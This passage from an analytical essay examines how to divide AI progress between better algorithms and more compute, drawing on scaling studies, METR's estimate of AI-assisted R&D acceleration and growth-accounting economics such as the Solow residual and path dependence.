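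To test part of the model, Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the time horizon rose fairly regularly with training compute, although it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. This supports the model's assumption about training compute, but doesn't test the more important one about experiments. The model also can't be evidence against a software intelligence explosion, because it rules one out by assuming that AI researchers, however many a company has, can't speed up progress without more compute.

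The acceleration at Anthropic is some evidence against that assumption. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance. The estimated doubling of the company's pace is uncertain. The figure ranges from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4× when METR includes other companies' models. The estimate is also hard for outsiders to check, because *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

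Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that extra research labour can help even when compute growth doesn't speed up. But he finds it plausible that compute will limit the acceleration to several times today's pace. Training compute was still growing, so Anthropic's experience doesn't show how much its progress depended on reaching new scales.

Compute for experiments may explain part of the acceleration too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute. Tadepalli uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

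progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Progress would be about 2.1 times as fast if research labour alone quadrupled, and 4 times as fast if research compute quadrupled too. If Anthropic increased its research compute in proportion to the extra labour from AI, the share of the acceleration due to AI would fall from 80% to less than half.

This formula assumes that labour can partly replace compute at any scale, which nobody has established. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes their attempt as inconclusive. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) says the answer may depend on the size of experiments. The limited data suggest that a software-driven intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow, but it is unclear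 whether they do.

One reply is that experiments come to need less compute. Eth and Davidson (2025) note in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that better algorithms have made both experiments and training runs more efficient. If training a model of a given quality takes a third as much compute as before, a company can train three times as many for its experiments. But this helps less with scale-dependent methods. If a method improves results only in training runs above 10^24 FLOP, each test of it still takes at least that much compute, however efficient other methods have become.

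Companies could measure the trade-off between labour and compute by randomly varying how much of each their research teams get. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests varying AI labour instead of human labour to make this cheaper. An even cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Larger scale may open up new methods

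Scale dependence could also make an explosion more likely. Forethought suggests that each new level of compute makes different improvements available. If so, and if compute grew to 10^32 FLOP and then stopped, AI researchers might find many methods that had never been useful before. Progress with fixed compute could then be faster than any historical estimate.

Forethought offers two analogies for why larger scales might have more room for improvement. The human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain, but people can do many calculations that no other primate can. There is also probably more to gain from organising 10,000 people well than from organising ten. These analogies make the idea plausible, but they don't show how many methods a larger scale would reveal, so the argument better supports wider uncertainty than faster progress.

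Progress with fixed compute also depends on when compute stops growing. If it stops soon after a large increase, researchers could still have many new methods to find, but a long pause would give them time to exhaust those methods.

The same reasoning applies to proposals to limit AI development. Forethought cites a draft international agreement that would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP. The draft also recommends restricting algorithmic research, partly because the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If much of that fall depended on growing compute, there would be less need to restrict research.

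## Whether the division has a single correct answer

The division has a single correct answer only if every better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. The gains from compute and from methods then add up on a logarithmic scale, and it doesn't matter which came first. But some methods save a larger proportion as training runs grow, so part of the progress depends on having both the new method and the extra compute. Even perfect measurements can't settle how to divide the credit for that part.

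### What each estimate held fixed

Every estimate of algorithmic progress depends on four choices: the older method used for comparison, the scale, the measure of performance, and which compute to count. The table compares seven estimates.

| Estimate | Reference method | Scale | Performance measure | Compute counted | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet | Below 10^18 FLOP | Top-5 accuracy of 79.1% | Final training run | 1.68× a year |
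| Ho and colleagues, language models | Average method of earlier years | Mostly 4×10^17 to 10^22 FLOP | Loss on newspaper and Wikipedia text | Final training run | 2.8× a year |
| Gundlach and colleagues | LSTM | 1.3×10^22 FLOP, extrapolated from about 10^18 | Loss on web text | Final training run | 2.1× a year |
| NanoGPT speedrun | A copy of GPT-2 | One model with 124 million parameters | Loss of 3.28 on web text | Final training run | 1.6× a year |
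| Recipes crossed with datasets | GPT-2's recipe and OpenWebText | 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP | Ten easy benchmarks | Final training run | 1.57× a year |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Earlier leading models | Frontier models | Scale built from 38 benchmarks | Training, leaving out distilled models | 6× a year |
| Ho and Berg | GPT models without reasoning | Frontier models | PhD-level science questions | Pretraining, leaving out longer answers | 9×, once |

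The speedrun gave a rate of 1.6× a year and the experiment that crossed recipes with datasets gave 1.57×, but the match seems to be accidental, because only the experiment's figure includes better data. For newer recipes alone, the experiment gave only 1.24× a year.

The rate also depends on the starting date. Gundlach and colleagues spread their 3,360× gain over 2012 to 2023, which gives 2.1× a year. They start in 2012 on the grounds that an LSTM of this general kind was already available then. But they took most of the LSTM's settings from work published in 2017, and the same gain spread over 2017 to 2023 is 3.9× a year.

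Even the common view that algorithms have improved faster than hardware depends on scale. Moore's law gives about 32× over ten years, far less than the 22,000× that Ho and colleagues estimated for algorithms. At 10^16 FLOP, however, Gundlach and colleagues think algorithms may have improved by only 20×, which would put hardware ahead.

### Two methods with different exponents

An invented example shows how much these choices matter even with no measurement error. Suppose the loss above the irreducible level is C^−0.05 with an old method and C^−0.06 with a new one, where C is compute in arbitrary units. A developer switches to the new method and increases compute from 1 to 10^6.

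| | Compute of 1 | Compute of 10^6 |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| New method | 1.00 | 0.44 |

The loss falls by a factor of 10^0.36 in total. If compute increases first, it reduces the loss by a factor of 10^0.30, and switching methods then contributes the remaining 10^0.06. On a logarithmic scale, the algorithm's share is 0.06 of 0.36, or 17%. If the developer switches methods first, the switch makes no difference, because the two methods perform equally well at a compute of 1, so the algorithm's share is 0%. The Shapley value, which averages the shares from the two orders, gives the algorithm 8%.

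We can also measure each change by how much of the gain depends on it. The developer would lose 17% of the gain without the new method and all of it without the extra compute. These losses add up to 117% because 17% of the gain requires both changes and so is counted twice.

The compute-equivalent gain also has more than one correct value, depending on the loss at which the methods are compared. The new method can reach the old method's final loss of 0.50 with a compute of 10^5, which is a gain of 10×. The old method would need a compute of 10^7.2 to reach the new method's final loss of 0.44, which is a gain of 16×.

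When progress is measured in effective compute, the choice of unit decides whether compute or the algorithm is counted first. In the old method's FLOP, effective compute rises from 1 to 10^7.2. Physical compute accounts for 6 of those 7.2 powers of ten, which leaves 17% for the algorithm. In the new method's FLOP, effective compute rises from 1 to 10^6, the same as physical compute, which leaves nothing for the algorithm. Using the older method as the unit, as most studies do, has the same effect as counting compute first. It gives the largest possible share to methods that help more at large scale, and the smallest to methods such as data filtering, whose benefit shrinks at large scale.

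The result also depends on the performance scale and the starting point. If we divide the fall in the loss instead of the fall in its logarithm, the algorithm's largest possible share drops from 17% to 11%. If compute starts at 10^3 instead of 1, the new method is already ahead when the comparison begins, and its share on the logarithmic scale is between 14% and 29%.

### Fast progress and no progress from the same models

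The rate of progress also depends on which model is used as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, trained with increasing amounts of compute, gains 63% a year relative to an LSTM but 0% relative to a dense transformer, because its advantage over the dense transformer stays at 2×.

The 63% is a measure of how fast compute grows. With the assumed growth in compute of 4.1× a year, it implies that the gain over an LSTM grows roughly as compute to the power of 0.35. Without any change in the underlying ideas, the same calculation would give 27% if compute only doubled each year, and zero if compute stopped growing.

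The 0% figure is less certain because it depends on the assumption that mixture-of-experts is worth 2× at every scale. If its advantage over dense models grows as C^0.10, as Tian and colleagues found, the measured rate against a dense transformer would be about 15% a year. The general point still holds, because 15% and 63% are very different rates for the same models.

Measured algorithmic progress can even be negative. The calculated gain from switching from Kaplan's rule for model size to the Chinchilla balance shrinks to almost nothing around 10^19 FLOP and then grows. As compute grew through this range, someone using Kaplan's rule as the reference would measure negative progress and then rapid positive progress, although neither rule had changed.

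This matters for forecasts because a company could truthfully report rapid, steady efficiency gains over an old method for years while its newest models were no more efficient than the ones it already had. Gundlach and colleagues stress that this warning differs from the familiar one that progress may stop. Even if gains over the old method continue exactly as predicted, they don't guarantee any improvement over current methods.

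### The Solow residual

Economists have a similar problem when they divide economic growth between technology and the accumulation of machines and workers. Their standard method comes from Robert Solow, who in 1957 wrote an economy's output as

Q = A × F(K, L)

where K is capital, L is labour and A is the efficiency with which the economy uses them. Nobody can observe A directly, so economists calculate its growth as whatever is left over:

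growth of A = growth of Q − s_K × growth of K − s_L × growth of L

Here s_K and s_L are the shares of income that go to capital and labour. This leftover is the Solow residual. According to figures in *Total Factor Productivity* (Hulten, 2001), output in the US private business sector grew 3.4% a year from 1948 to 1996, while labour grew 1.4% and capital 3.7%. With income shares of about 65% for labour and 35% for capital, the inputs explain 2.2 percentage points of the growth, and the residual is the other 1.2.

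Researchers often estimate algorithmic progress by subtracting the effect of more compute from the rise in capability and attributing the rest to better methods. This remainder has the same weakness as the residual in studies of economic growth, which the economist Moses Abramovitz called a "measure of our ignorance". Both include measurement errors and any inputs that nobody counted, as well as innovation.

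Hulten describes how Dale Jorgenson and Zvi Griliches measured capital and labour more carefully in 1967 and found that the residual had almost disappeared. Edward Denison then showed that part of this result came from an adjustment for how heavily firms used their equipment, and that without it the residual was far from zero. Counting the compute that goes into teacher models or synthetic data could similarly shrink estimates of algorithmic progress.

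In the other episode, a 1981 study of the US electrical machinery industry, Prucha and Nadiri attributed only 35% of the residual to technical innovation and 42% to economies of scale. Gundlach's group similarly concluded that much of the progress in language models that looked like invention came from growth in scale.

Solow's formula assumes that better technology raises output by the same proportion for every combination of capital and labour. The equivalent assumption for AI is that a method has the same compute-equivalent gain at every scale. When this assumption fails, the residual can become path dependent, meaning its total depends on the order of events as well as the start and end points.

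Hulten illustrates path dependence with an economy that moves from one state to another and returns by a different route. The developer in the example above could make such a trip:

1. Increase compute from 1 to 10^6 with the old method. This counts as growth in compute.
2. Switch to the new method. This counts as a gain of at least 10× from algorithms.
3. Cut compute back to 1 with the new method.
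4. Return to the old method. At this scale the methods are equally good, so this counts as no loss.

The developer ends up with exactly the original model, but an index of algorithmic progress has risen at least tenfold. Repeating the process would bring the total increase to at least a hundredfold.

How much credit a discovery gets depends on whether it comes before or after training runs grow. Forethought gives the example of a method that would be a 3× improvement if researchers found it today, but a 100× improvement if they found it later, when training runs were larger. The delay would increase measured algorithmic progress, even though developers would have gone without the method in the meantime.

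### What a series of results can't show

Path dependence is a problem even when researchers know exactly how each method performs. Often they don't, and there is a theorem in economics about what researchers can learn from historical data alone.

Suppose wages rise and firms start to use more machines per worker. This may be because firms find it easy to replace workers with machines, or because technology has changed in a way that favours one input over the other, which economists call biased technical change. Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved in 1978 that economists can't use observations of a single economy over time to distinguish these explanations unless they assume something about the form of production or of technical change. Stewart and Li explain in *Are factor biases and substitution identifiable?* that a different production function, with any chosen ease of substitution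 or any chosen bias, could have produced the same data.

Later economists tried to work around the theorem by assuming a particular formula for production and a smooth path for technology. This gave encouraging results for the United States and the euro area. Stewart and Li applied the same approach to Canadian data for 1961 to 2012, which they considered better suited, but it largely failed. Several different sets of estimates fitted the data well, and the effects were hard to separate.

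A simple version of the problem arises with AI. Suppose that the compute of the best model grows tenfold each year and its loss above the irreducible level falls by 13%. Two explanations fit this record perfectly:

| | Scaling exponent | Yearly gain from better methods | Algorithms' share of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady innovation | 0.05 | 1.58× | 17% |
| One method throughout | 0.06 | None | 0% |

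More years of the same data wouldn't help, because both explanations predict the same loss every year.

The theorem applies only loosely to AI. It concerns an economy with two inputs whose prices economists can observe, while the usual question about AI is how to separate one input, compute, from everything else. The closest match is the trouble Ho and colleagues had telling whether better methods had saved parameters or data, even after they assumed constant rates of progress.

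Whitfill and Wu ran into a similar problem when they tried to estimate how easily AI companies can replace compute with researchers, and their results were inconclusive. Researchers and compute looked like easy substitutes when they measured compute in FLOP, but when they measured it by the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run, extra researchers seemed to be of little use without more experiments.

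AI researchers with enough compute can retrain an old model design at several scales, whereas economists can't rerun the economy of 1961 with the capital of 2012. In the example above, a few such runs would show whether the old method's exponent was 0.05 or 0.06, and so which explanation was right. Gundlach's group ran this kind of experiment on LSTMs.

The advantage mostly disappears at the largest scales, because nobody is likely to pay to train an LSTM with as much compute as GPT-4. Researchers have to extrapolate instead by assuming a formula, as the economists did.

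Ordinary scaling experiments measure only how capability responds to more compute with a given method. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that capability can respond differently to better algorithms if algorithms improve faster at large scale.

Better experiments could therefore establish what each method would achieve with each amount of compute, but not how to divide the credit between algorithms and compute. In the example with two exponents, we know both curves exactly, and the algorithm's share still ranges from 0% to 17%.

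### Changes that make larger runs possible

A compute-equivalent gain compares two methods that both work. Some changes to a training recipe have a different kind of value, because a large run would fail without them.

Suppose an old training recipe works well up to 10^22 FLOP but breaks down in any larger run because the parameter updates grow out of control. A new way of normalizing the signals inside the network makes no difference up to that point, but keeps training stable up to 10^25 FLOP. The gain from the new recipe is 1× at every loss the old one can reach, and undefined at any lower loss, because no amount of compute would get the old recipe there.

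The order of events now determines who gets all the credit. If compute grows first, the extra compute is useless until the new recipe arrives, so the recipe gets 100% of the credit. If the recipe comes first, it changes nothing until compute grows, so it gets 0%. The Shapley value splits the credit equally, which shows only that both were necessary.

Some of the components that Gundlach and colleagues tested seem to have this kind of value. Switching to RMSNorm and changing the learning-rate schedule saved little compute, but the group says such changes make training much more reliable.

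Their comparison of optimizers is another example. AdamW was 1.67 times as efficient as the older SGD when the models trained on batches of 64 passages. With batches of more than 128, the group found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer trained with SGD. Large training runs need large batches to keep thousands of chips busy, so a company may gain much more than 1.67× from AdamW. But SGD can come close to AdamW with the right settings, so better tuning might remove some of the difficulty.

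Engineering changes can be essential without affecting the FLOP count. Developers have to split the largest models across many chips, and the software for this makes otherwise impractical runs possible. Teaching a model to follow instructions after pretraining makes it more useful but does not make pretraining more efficient, so a measure based on pretraining loss does not capture the improvement. Gundlach and colleagues suggest describing progress in several dimensions, including efficiency, stability, capability and the cost of using a model.

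A change of this kind does have an ordinary multiplier if developers could have worked around the problem. Suppose runs with the old recipe crashed repeatedly, and restarting them wasted a fifth of all compute. Fixing the crashes would be equivalent to giving the developer 1.25× the compute, but the saving would appear only if the compute count included failed attempts.

According to *Technology and Growth*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, the economist Richard Nelson drew a more general conclusion about economic growth. He held that if technology and capital are complements, so that growth in one makes the other more valuable, it makes little sense to divide the credit between them. The underlying idea dates back to at least 1952, when Abramovitz wrote that using new knowledge nearly always requires some investment in equipment, as Nelson notes in *An Agenda for Formal Growth Theory*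 (1994).

For AI, the strength of this objection depends on the algorithmic change. The objection is decisive for a change that only makes larger runs possible, and serious for the transformer, whose advantage over the LSTM seems to grow with scale. It matters much less for the activation function SwiGLU. Gundlach's group measured a gain of about 1.17× from SwiGLU in a small model, and found little sign that the gains from such changes depend on scale.

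### When a single figure is good enough

Many practical decisions depend on how much new methods help at a particular scale, and can be made without dividing credit between algorithms and compute. The gain can differ between scales, so different figures can be correct for different decisions. A developer planning a run of 10^25 FLOP needs to know only how much compute a new method would save in that run. A forecaster who expects compute to stop growing needs the gain from new methods at the existing scale. Someone estimating what would have happened without a particular invention needs its gain at the scale developers actually reached.

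Hulten similarly argues that biased technical change doesn't necessarily make the Solow residual a wrong measure of productivity, but that it is a mistake to treat productivity growth and technical change as the same thing. Likewise, a compute-equivalent gain correctly measures the compute saved at one level of performance, even if it is a poor guide to how inventive researchers have been.

Frequent comparisons also reduce the ambiguity. Economists make them with chained indexes, which update the basis of comparison often and link the results. Suppose that in the example with two exponents, compute grows tenfold a year for six years while the exponent rises evenly from 0.05 to 0.06. A single comparison over the whole period gives algorithms between 0% and 17% of the credit. Six linked yearly comparisons give algorithms between 7% and 10%. With more frequent comparisons, the range narrows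 towards 8%.

That 8% is correct only if methods improved evenly. If developers had switched to the new method in the first year, the linked comparisons would attribute at most 3% to algorithms, and if they had switched in the last year, at least 14%. Adoption dates are historical facts, so relying on them is less arbitrary than choosing an order of events.

Linking can still give results that some people would find unfair. Gundlach's group estimates that the transformer gave a gain of about 77× over the LSTM at 2017 compute levels. A chained index would credit the transformer with that gain when developers adopted it, but credit the later growth in its advantage to compute. The transformer's inventors might reasonably object, since the extra compute would have been much less useful without their design.

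The most precise claims avoid this argument by specifying the reference method, the scale, the performance measure and which compute is included. For instance, calculations by Gundlach and colleagues imply that a developer following Kaplan's rule with 10^23 FLOP could have reached the same loss with 7.3 times less compute in the final run by using the Chinchilla balance. That figure may be wrong, since it relies on constants that other researchers have corrected, but a large enough experiment could find the correct value.
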